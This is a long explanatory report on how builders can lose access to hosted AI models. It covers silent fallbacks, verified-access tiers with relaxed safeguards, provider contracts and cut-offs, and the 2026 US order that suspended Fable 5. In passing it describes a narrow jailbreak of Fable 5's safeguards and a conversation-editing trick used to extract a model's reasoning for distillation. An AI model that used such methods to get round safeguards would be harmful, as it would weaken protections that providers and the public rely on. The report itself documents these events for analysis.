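| Fable 5 on AI development, at launch | Fable 5, deliberately weakened | No reliable way |
| Fable 5 on cybersecurity, July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Receives a notice |
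| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | The same model, or no answer | Sees a message |

When a provider gives notice of a fallback, the builder's software can record the event, tell the user or try a different provider. If the provider gives no notice, a researcher comparing models may publish results that attribute GPT-5.2's mistakes to GPT-5.3-Codex.

### The same model with different safeguards

Even a perfect text classifier could not always tell a defender from an attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which either might ask. Providers therefore ask some customers to prove who they are and relax the filters for those who qualify. Under the invented numbers from earlier, if a vetted group sends 100,000 legitimate requests and only one harmful one, a threshold of 0.9 blocks 100 legitimate requests and misses 0.4 harmful ones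 on average, so the provider has little reason to set it lower.

Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of organisations working on defensive cybersecurity through Project Glasswing. For their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic set out two ways to qualify for reduced safeguards. The Life Sciences Verification Program, run with the US government, gives approved professionals access to Mythos 5.1 for biology. At the September launch, the Cyber Verification Program offered some Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic promised to add Mythos models soon. Only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1 at that time.

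OpenAI has opened its programme, now called Daybreak, to more people. In April 2026, when Anthropic was limiting an earlier Mythos model to about 40 organisations, OpenAI added access levels that gave users more capability if they completed more verification, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

| Level | What the customer gets | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
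| Standard | General models, including GPT-6 Astra, with normal safeguards | No application needed |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but not on GPT-6 Astra | Individuals and organisations |
| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra as well, plus models specialised for security work | Businesses and enterprises |

Moving from Blue to Red expands access much more than moving from standard access to Blue, at least for offensive techniques. it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* describes an OpenAI test of requests on subjects such as bypassing authentication. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and about 2% under Blue, while the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber answered 57.3%. Blue is meant for defensive work such as reviewing code and checking patches, for which there is no comparable figure.

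To qualify for Blue, an individual must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and protect the account with a physical security key. Organisations describe their security work and the workflows they want to support. OpenAI reviews each request, and no contract or purchase guarantees approval. Approved customers may use Daybreak only internally, so a company that sells a security product cannot use its own access to serve its customers and must go through a separate partner programme.

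The status is easier to lose than to get. An individual can lose it by switching off the account's security settings, removing the last qualifying key or moving to an ineligible plan. Existing individual users had until 1 October 2026 to meet the key requirement, regardless of the terms when they joined. A user who corrects the problem must still apply again and may be refused. OpenAI also removed some Blue users after finding a fault in its own verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, without promising to restore their access.

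Customers can also lose privileges when they upgrade. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6.2 Sol, so a security team that moves to either newer model gets the standard safeguards again unless it obtains Red. If a request doesn't specify an access level, earlier models use the highest level available to the customer, but models from GPT-6.1 Terra onwards apply standard safeguards. An approved team that relied on the old default would therefore start seeing refusals after changing only the model name in its code.

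### Rules that apply to the whole service

None of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied ties its content policy to a model version. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's policies each cover the whole service. Pinning a snapshot therefore doesn't keep the rules from changing, and a product that complied with them at release can break a rule written later.

Providers can also change the filters without changing the model. In the two months after Fable 5 launched, Anthropic gave it a visible safeguard for AI development, a stricter cybersecurity filter and a looser biology filter, all under the same model name. It announced the stricter cybersecurity filter the day before customers regained access. Promises of 60 days' or six months' notice before a model is retired do not apply to such changes.

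A product's users can also trigger a restriction on its builder. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer can lose access to models that OpenAI rates High or Critical for cybersecurity if suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds. If the builder labels each end user with a separate identifier, OpenAI may restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without those identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation. Customers who think a restriction is a mistake can ask for access back before the seven days end. Sending the identifiers is therefore worthwhile for any product with many users, since it takes little work compared with handling a week's outage.

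Providers can introduce rules more gradually. Some people had been editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's thinking, in order to extract its reasoning and train other models on it. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic made this impossible for new API accounts. Existing accounts can still do it but will lose the ability with future models. Anthropic expects the change to affect a small number of customers' integrations, whose builders have time to adapt. This was a technical restriction rather than a change to the written policy, but it shows that a provider can tie a new rule to a model release.

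Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring providers to log every change to a classifier, system prompt or routing rule within a fixed period. A significant shift in refusals on a standard set of test prompts would require a new safety evaluation. Only two of the nine providers currently flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes. A log entry can give the date and general subject of a change without revealing where the new boundary lies. That would be enough to tell a builder when to rerun the tests, and it would address a provider's possible objection that disclosure helps people get around the filter, which was Anthropic's worry about visible safeguards.

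## Customers cut off by the provider

A provider can cut off one customer entirely while others keep access to the model, whereas a filter usually removes only part of a service. How easily the provider can cut off a customer depends first on their contract. Large customers negotiate their own agreements and rarely publish them, but most builders accept a standard contract when they sign up.

### What the contracts allow

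Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow it to end the agreement without giving a reason, on 30 days' notice. OpenAI's standard contract, the Services Agreement, gives customers more protection. Under the May 2025 version, OpenAI can normally end the contract early only if the customer becomes insolvent or fails to fix a serious breach within 30 days, though it can still decline to renew when the term runs out.

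| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Ending without a breach | 30 days' notice | No general right during the term |
| Ending for a breach | 30 days to fix it | 30 days to fix it |
| Grounds for suspension | Attack or risk to the service, breach, legal bar, material rise in cost, loss of a supplier | Legal requirement, breach, security emergency |
| Notice of suspension | Reasonable efforts | Reasonable efforts, or none if necessary |
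| Banned competition | Building a competing product or service | Training competing models on outputs |
| Wait before arbitration | 45 days | 60 days |
| Most a customer can recover | Last 12 months' fees | Last 12 months' fees, with exceptions |

OpenAI has since replaced this version with one that took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to such contracts. Its summary of OpenAI's business terms lists the third ground for suspension as preventing harm, which sounds broader than a security emergency, though the summary may not match the clause. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November, override a customer's agreement wherever the two conflict.

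The 30-day periods protect customers less than they appear to, because either company can suspend a customer without waiting for the 30 days to pass. Anthropic only has to reasonably believe that the customer, or one of the customer's users, has broken the rules. It accepts no liability for any loss that a suspension causes.

A customer who disputes a cutoff has few remedies. Anthropic's terms require the two sides to try to settle a dispute informally for 45 days before either can go to arbitration, so a customer given 30 days' notice loses access about two weeks before an arbitrator can hear the case. The terms let the customer ask a court for an injunction in the meantime, but a court is unlikely to grant one against a provider that has given the agreed notice.

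Losses are also hard to recover. Suppose a company paid Anthropic $200,000 over the past year and lost $3 million in sales when its product stopped working. It could claim at most the $200,000 it had paid, and only by showing that Anthropic broke the contract. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and the cost of a substitute. OpenAI sets the same cap but lifts it for gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

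If OpenAI ends an agreement because the customer breached it, the customer immediately owes whatever remains of its minimum spending commitment. OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms* also let the company suspend or terminate a prepaid balance along with the account.

Anthropic's competing-use clause is broader than OpenAI's. OpenAI forbids customers to "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete" with its own. Anthropic's clause also covers training, and it forbids customers to "access the Services to build a competing product or service" without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic sells a coding agent, a chat application and tools for office work, so on a literal reading many of its customers need that approval, including nearly every company that sells a coding assistant. Anthropic doesn't enforce the clause that way, since such companies are among its largest customers, but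 customers who compete with it depend on its continued tolerance.

Google sells Gemini under more than one contract. Its general terms for APIs have long let it end a customer's access at any time, for any reason and without liability. Its cloud agreement, which larger companies tend to use, has provided for 30 days' notice. Like the other two, Google forbids customers from using its service to develop competing models.

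A provider can also drop a customer because another company buys it. Google's cloud agreement has let either side terminate within a limited period after the other changes owners, and OpenAI negotiated a similar right in its contract with the coding tool Cursor. Anthropic's standard terms contain no such clause, but Anthropic hardly needs one because it can terminate on 30 days' notice.

### Windsurf, OpenAI and xAI

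Anthropic made the first three well-known cut-offs. In spring 2025 the press reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, whose code editor relied heavily on Claude. On 3 June Windsurf's chief executive announced that Anthropic had withdrawn nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models, with less than five days' notice. Anthropic had also not given Windsurf direct access to the Claude 4 models when they came out in May.

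An Anthropic co-founder said publicly that it would be odd for the company to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for customers who would stay. He did not accuse Windsurf of breaking any rule. It's unclear why the usual 30 days' notice did not apply, but Anthropic had reduced Windsurf's capacity without ending the relationship, and a contract can treat a reduction differently from a termination.

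Windsurf's users kept some access to Claude. The company bought some capacity from other hosts and let users connect their own Anthropic accounts, but it stopped offering Claude to free users. It also offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Another start-up, Cognition, then bought the company, and Claude returned. The episode lasted about six weeks and ended because OpenAI, the prospective owner Anthropic objected to, never took over.

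Wired reported on Friday 1 August 2025 that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's API access on Tuesday 29 July, so sources give two dates for the cut-off. OpenAI's staff had connected Claude to internal tools and were comparing it with their own models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic called this a breach of its terms and said OpenAI's engineers had been using Anthropic's coding tools ahead of the release of GPT-5.

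OpenAI replied that laboratories routinely test one another's models and that its own API remained open to Anthropic. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The disagreement was therefore about where evaluation ends and product development begins. A developer who compares a rival's model with their own on coding tasks will often use the results to improve their own, so the two activities differ only in purpose. Anthropic's clause lets Anthropic make the first judgment about what that purpose is.

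In January 2026 the newsletter Core Memory reported that engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had lost access to Claude through Cursor. An xAI co-founder told staff that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was enforcing a new policy against all its major competitors. He expected xAI's productivity to suffer but thought the loss would push the company to build its own coding tools.

xAI's engineers were customers of Cursor, so the cut-off reached them through another company's product. Anthropic's terms provide for this, because they forbid a customer to support anyone else's attempt to build a competitor. If Cursor had refused to block xAI, it could have put its own access at risk.

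| Customer | Date | Reason given | Notice | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | June 2025 | Expected sale to OpenAI; scarce capacity | Under 5 days | Claude returned in July 2025 |
| OpenAI | 29 July 2025 | Breach of the competing-use terms | None reported | Exception for benchmarking and safety tests |
| xAI | January 2026 | Policy on major competitors, as Cursor relayed it | None reported | SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026 |
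| Cursor | 28 August 2026 | New owner's record with OpenAI | 76 days | New agreement on 2 December 2026 |

### The Cursor cut-off that did not happen

SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February 2026, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying the editor. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, given the past conduct of other companies that Musk controls. Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken its contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

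OpenAI's custom contract with Cursor let it cancel within a limited period after a change of control, without having to show that Cursor had done anything wrong. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the end date, which it described as the maximum notice the contract provided. That date was exactly 90 days after the purchase closed, so the contract probably counted the notice period from the closing. OpenAI also decided not to give Cursor any future models, including the forthcoming Astra.

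Developers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor, but only by entering API keys from their own OpenAI accounts and paying standard prices. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, noted that several of the editor's most convenient features depend on access that runs through Cursor itself. Personal keys also don't help companies that buy Cursor to get one bill and one set of controls for all their programmers.

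How much Cursor stood to lose is uncertain. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said on X that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of its user traffic. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that figure, and Truell had reason to play down the loss. A share of traffic can also understate how much customers value having the choice of those models. Cursor was better placed than most builders to replace a supplier, because it trained models itself and by then had an owner with a strong model. It had also released Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceX's AI unit in July.

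The cut-off never took place. OpenAI extended Cursor's access when the 12 November deadline arrived and, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, set no new end date. SpaceX retired the Cursor name on 30 November and now calls the product Grok Build. Two days later the companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the product (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*).

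Grok Build's users now have access to the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. If OpenAI kept to its August decision, people who relied on Cursor's built-in access went without OpenAI's new models for about three months but kept the old ones. OpenAI says the agreement strengthens protections around the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both teams made the agreement possible. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, a Reuters report, states that neither company disclosed the financial terms. The companies also haven't explained how the protections work.

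Because of the threat, any company that had standardised on Cursor had to put time into planning between August and December for the loss of OpenAI's models, whether or not the cut-off happened.

### Rules about where a customer is and who owns it

Providers sometimes cut off a whole category of customers for reasons unrelated to anything those customers have done. In June 2024 OpenAI gave API users in places it does not support, including China, about two weeks' notice that it would block their traffic from 9 July. OpenAI had never officially offered the API there, but developers had reached it through foreign servers and intermediaries. Chinese model companies immediately offered discounts and help switching to their models, while Microsoft said that its own service for customers in China would not change.

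A Chinese company can get around a location block by opening an account through a subsidiary in Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic added a rule against serving any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in regions it doesn't support, wherever the customer operates. Anthropic argued that the law in countries such as China could force these companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to help build competing models. The Financial Times reported an Anthropic executive's estimate that the rule would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

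The ownership rule is Anthropic's own policy, separate from any government order to cut off foreign users. Anthropic's commercial terms include its list of supported regions by reference, so a customer the rule excludes is in breach and Anthropic can suspend its account. A European start-up could be excluded by selling a majority stake to a Chinese group, even if its product stayed the same. Because the rule counts indirect ownership, the start-up may have to trace its investors' investors to know whether it is affected.

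Neither rule stops a determined company. The 50% threshold leaves out minority stakes, and a company can still buy access through a reseller that doesn't check its customers. But legitimate businesses usually can't build on such access, because it may end without warning and the reseller may secretly substitute a different model.

### Suspected misuse, mistakes and appeals

Suspension for suspected misuse affects far more accounts than disputes between rivals do. Anthropic reported that it banned more than a million accounts in the second half of 2025, and that the number it restored on appeal was in the low thousands. Most of the banned accounts were probably personal accounts on its chat service, many of them used for spam or fraud. Individuals have less protection than businesses. Anthropic's consumer terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, allow it to suspend or end access "at any time without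 notice to you" if it believes the user has broken the rules.

These figures do not measure the error rate. People who register fake accounts in bulk will not appeal against losing them, so the small number of restored accounts is weak evidence of how often Anthropic bans honest users. Some honest users give up or open a new account instead of appealing, and a provider can wrongly reject an appeal. To estimate the error rate, a provider would have to review a random sample of its bans, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published such a review.

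In January 2026 Anthropic began blocking outside programs that imitated Claude Code. People had been using them to run other harnesses on a flat monthly subscription, which costs much less than doing the same work through the API. Customers could still use those harnesses by paying for the API, so for most people the block meant a higher bill. An Anthropic employee said that the new checks had also automatically banned some accounts by mistake and that the company was reversing those bans.

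A banned user can appeal to Anthropic through a web form. Businesses have somewhat more protection. If OpenAI suspends one under the May 2025 agreement, it must make reasonable efforts to restore access promptly once it has checked that the customer has fixed the problem. Anthropic makes a similar commitment. Neither suspension clause sets a deadline for a decision or provides for a reviewer outside the company. The arbitration clauses apply in principle, but a small company that depends on one model may lose its customers during the 45 or 60 days of waiting.

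A builder can sometimes avoid suspension when the suspected offender is one of its product's users. If that user has an individual account, OpenAI's agreement lets OpenAI ask the builder to remove the account, and OpenAI acts itself only if the builder doesn't do so promptly.

### Enforcing a contract or shutting out a rival

OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly said that they cut off competitors to protect their terms. OpenAI has the best evidence for this explanation in the Cursor case. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that Musk acknowledged under oath that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its Grok models. A coding tool like Cursor produces many such outputs, and Cursor now belonged to the same group as xAI, which had broken the terms. IDC points out that developers who bring their own keys have a direct contract with OpenAI, which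 could make misuse easier to trace.

The case against the providers is that they compete with companies they sell models to. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and OpenAI sells Codex. IDC, a market research firm, concluded that OpenAI's decision turned model access into "a competitive instrument" and would strengthen Codex by removing a leading alternative. It also noted that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models. Truell complained that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure for our business".

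Anthropic's record is harder to explain as even-handed enforcement. It restricted Windsurf when a competitor was expected to buy it, and cut off xAI's engineers because they worked for a competitor. But it kept supplying Cursor after xAI's parent company bought it. IDC suspects that Anthropic's use of SpaceX's computing capacity influenced the decision to keep supplying Cursor. Clubic cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for that capacity. This motive is plausible but unconfirmed, and Anthropic may simply have valued the sales to Cursor. Either way, commercial interest must have played some part, because Anthropic treated Windsurf and Cursor differently even though a competitor owned, or was expected to own, each of them.

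OpenAI's December agreement with SpaceX supports both readings. If OpenAI mainly wanted to weaken a rival to Codex, it gave up a great deal by supplying that rival with its best models. If it mainly feared that SpaceX would train on its outputs, stronger protections would have removed the obstacle, which is OpenAI's account. But the protections are secret, and TechCrunch suggested that OpenAI also wanted more revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to sell OpenAI computing power. Clubic relays these motives as guesses. The August notice may also have served as a bargaining move.

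Competition law could in principle settle some of these disputes. Companies are normally free to choose their customers, and the main exceptions are for companies with great market power. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the US Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a dominant ski operator that had ended a long and profitable arrangement with its smaller rival. In *Commercial Solvents* (1974), the European Court of Justice ruled against a dominant supplier of a raw material that stopped selling to an existing customer when it decided to make the end product itself. This fairly closely resembles a model provider cutting off a customer after launching its own coding agent. US courts, however, have read *Aspen Skiing* narrowly since 2004.

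A complainant would have difficulty showing that the provider was dominant. Windsurf could offer Gemini while it waited for Claude, and Cursor had Claude and Grok. If OpenAI's models really handled only 5% of Cursor's traffic, losing them would not have shut Cursor out of the market. A complaint would be much stronger if the provider's model had no close substitute, or if several providers refused the same customer at once.

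No competition authority appears to have opened a public case over any of the four cut-offs. The nearest precedent concerns access to customers, where it is easier to show that a company is dominant. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend a rule that barred rival AI chatbots from WhatsApp's interface for businesses, and the European Commission opened an investigation the same month.

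The European Union's rules on dependence on cloud providers protect customers who want to leave a provider. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026), cloud customers have been able since September 2025 to switch provider on two months' notice and move their data within 30 days. No authority or court has ruled on whether a model API counts as a cloud service under these rules. Even if it does, the rules were not written for the situation of Cursor's European users, whose supplier chose to end their access. The notice they received came from a contract between two American companies, which the users had never seen.

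## Access withdrawn by order of a government

A provider can reverse its own decision to cut off a customer, as OpenAI did with Cursor, but it cannot set aside a government order. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. By several accounts this was the first export control aimed at particular AI models; earlier ones had covered chips and other hardware (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). Within five hours Anthropic had switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans.

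### From release to return

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government of the date several times and the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). On Thursday evening Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. Amazon's motive is hard to judge, because it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power.

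Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 pm Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no further details. Anthropic left them running. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

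In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report that Newstimes republished as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

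Lutnick reversed the first letter with two more. On 26 June he exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models.

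| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | All customers | A small group of security partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Listed US organisations, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| From 1 July | All customers | Listed US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

Fable 5 returned conditionally, with a stricter cybersecurity filter. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, lists Anthropic's three commitments: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. He set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or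 appeal.

### Why an order about foreigners reached everyone

A provider can estimate where a request comes from, and Anthropic already blocked access from China. The June order, however, depended on nationality. It covered a Canadian working in Texas but not an American working in Toronto, and a provider cannot reliably tell the two apart by network address or payment card. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately.

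Checking citizenship is even harder through an API, because Anthropic knows which company pays for access but usually knows nothing about the people using that company's product. To comply selectively, it would have had to make every company building on its API check the citizenship of every end user, on a Friday evening, with criminal penalties for mistakes.

The 26 June exemption avoided the problem by naming organisations and covering their foreign staff, so nobody had to check individual users' nationality. If the first order had been written that way, many American customers would have kept access, though most foreign customers would still have lost it. It is unclear whether the officials who drafted the first letter expected Anthropic to turn the models off for everyone.

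Simon Willison had a script send Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute that evening, and he published the log in a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's announcement, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026). The model answered normally at 9:57 pm Eastern. At 9:59 pm the API returned a 404 error, the code customers get for a retired model, with a message to use Opus 4.8. Anthropic's other models kept working, so software with a fallback continued to run with some loss of quality, but software that could call only Fable 5 stopped.

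Customers who bought access through another company lost it too. Developers can call many providers' models through Vercel's AI Gateway. In *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, Vercel announced that the suspension covered all users and that the company did not know "if or when" access would return. On 1 July, Zheng (2026) announced in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* that the model was back, and advised developers to list fallback models in case the new filter blocked a request. Anthropic restored the model on its own platforms first and promised to re-enable it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible.

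Some customers may have been using Fable 5 without choosing it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, singles out integrations that automatically adopt the newest model. It advises companies to check aliases, routing rules and fallback settings for any that still lead to the suspended models.

### Is an API call an export?

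The June letter was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce sends privately to tell one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this use unprecedented.

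Commerce cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A section of the Export Administration Regulations allows Commerce to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end user" in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the reported cyber capabilities gave that concern some factual basis, but knew of no precedent for using the section to cover every foreign person in every country.

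The harder legal question is whether a foreigner's use of a hosted model counts as an export. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule clearly covers a foreign engineer who can copy the model's weights, but it is less clear that it covers an API customer, who never sees them.

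The Commerce Department's past positions are the best evidence against the order. In three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

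One defense of the order, suggested by Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is that some of the model's answers could themselves be controlled technology, since the regulations cover information needed to develop certain restricted items, including tools for cyberattacks. Justifying a ban on all foreign use would also require showing that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers. Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face.

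The other defence relies on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. If a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model by querying it at scale, then access begins to look like a transfer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the deemed-export rule expressly excludes ordinary compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can work back from one to something like its source code. The essay adds that the letter targeted the models as a whole and did not mention particular outputs.

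The legal theory could apply to builders' own staff. Suppose a Chicago company employs a Brazilian engineer on a work visa, and its coding tool calls Fable 5. If an answer from the model is a release of technology, the tool exports technology to Brazil each time she uses it. The June letter put the licence requirement on Anthropic, but Greenberg Traurig warns that companies with such tools may need their own controls. It recommends finding out which employees and contractors can use a restricted model, directly or through an automated agent, and recording when access stopped and which model replaced it.

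No court appears to have decided any of this. Four members of Congress from both parties asked Commerce for its legal basis, its technical evaluations and its criteria for lifting the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). One of their twelve questions was whether Commerce had skipped the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires for new controls on emerging technology. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that Commerce's letters did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

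### The government's case and Anthropic's

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public statement of the government's case, reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had shown that users could get past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos 5. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Commerce acted reluctantly after Amodei refused. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort" in a Politico report quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

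Officials also asked the National Security Agency to review the findings. According to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026), the agency replied that it believed Fable 5's guardrails could be stripped away. That would be much more serious than a list of bugs. An administration official told Axios that no other model reached the level Mythos had set. On that reasoning, the bypass was a concern however minor the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report were, because it might lead to something worse.

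Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it by distillation. This suspicion may have been a further reason for the order. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. The report does not establish which organisation gained access or how.

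Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. Before release, government testers, outside firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful tasks. Anthropic also said that weaker models could find the same flaws. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no company could release a model.

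Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, but that this order met none of those conditions. Amodei had argued for giving governments a similar power in an essay published days earlier.

Some outsiders agreed with Anthropic on the technical question. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. Anthropic reported that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre found both the company's old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

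Anthropic's first statement described the technique as finding a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities and did not mention the exploit code, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 June. The two sides describe Friday's calls differently. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model. Sacks could call that a refusal, while Anthropic could see it as a reasonable reply to a demand without details.

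Politics may also have played a part. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order as proof that he had been right to remove the company. Sacks denied any connection. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, not on a phone call. The strongest objection to the order is that the government has not disclosed its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether it reacted to a real flaw or overreacted to a weak report.

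### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary route

On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted partners and delayed the public launch. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that it did so at the US government's request. This is well supported, since OpenAI described the limit as a short-term step towards wider release in the following weeks, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the process was not quite "optimal". No customer lost a model they had been using, and nobody has reported a formal order to OpenAI.

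An executive order of 2 June had set up the framework for such requests. Developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. The order explicitly disclaims mandatory licensing. But Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the framework. Spencer Fane concluded that the June episode had made the voluntary framework coercive in practice.

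A delayed launch makes builders wait, but they can plan around it, and nothing they have already built stops working. For that reason, the GPT-5.6 limit is probably the less harmful of the two procedures, even if the request was hard to refuse.

### How other governments and customers responded

The European Commission said that measures against the risks of advanced AI should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for tech sovereignty, wrote that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, 2026, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*).

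Politicians who agree on little else drew the same lesson about relying on foreign technology. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026; republished in Armenian by mitk.am) collected their statements. Bruno Retailleau, a conservative candidate for the French presidency, argued that a nation dependent on others for its technology can be disconnected overnight. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that British companies and hospitals had been testing the model when a foreign government switched it off. Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, wrote that he wanted his Fable 5 back.

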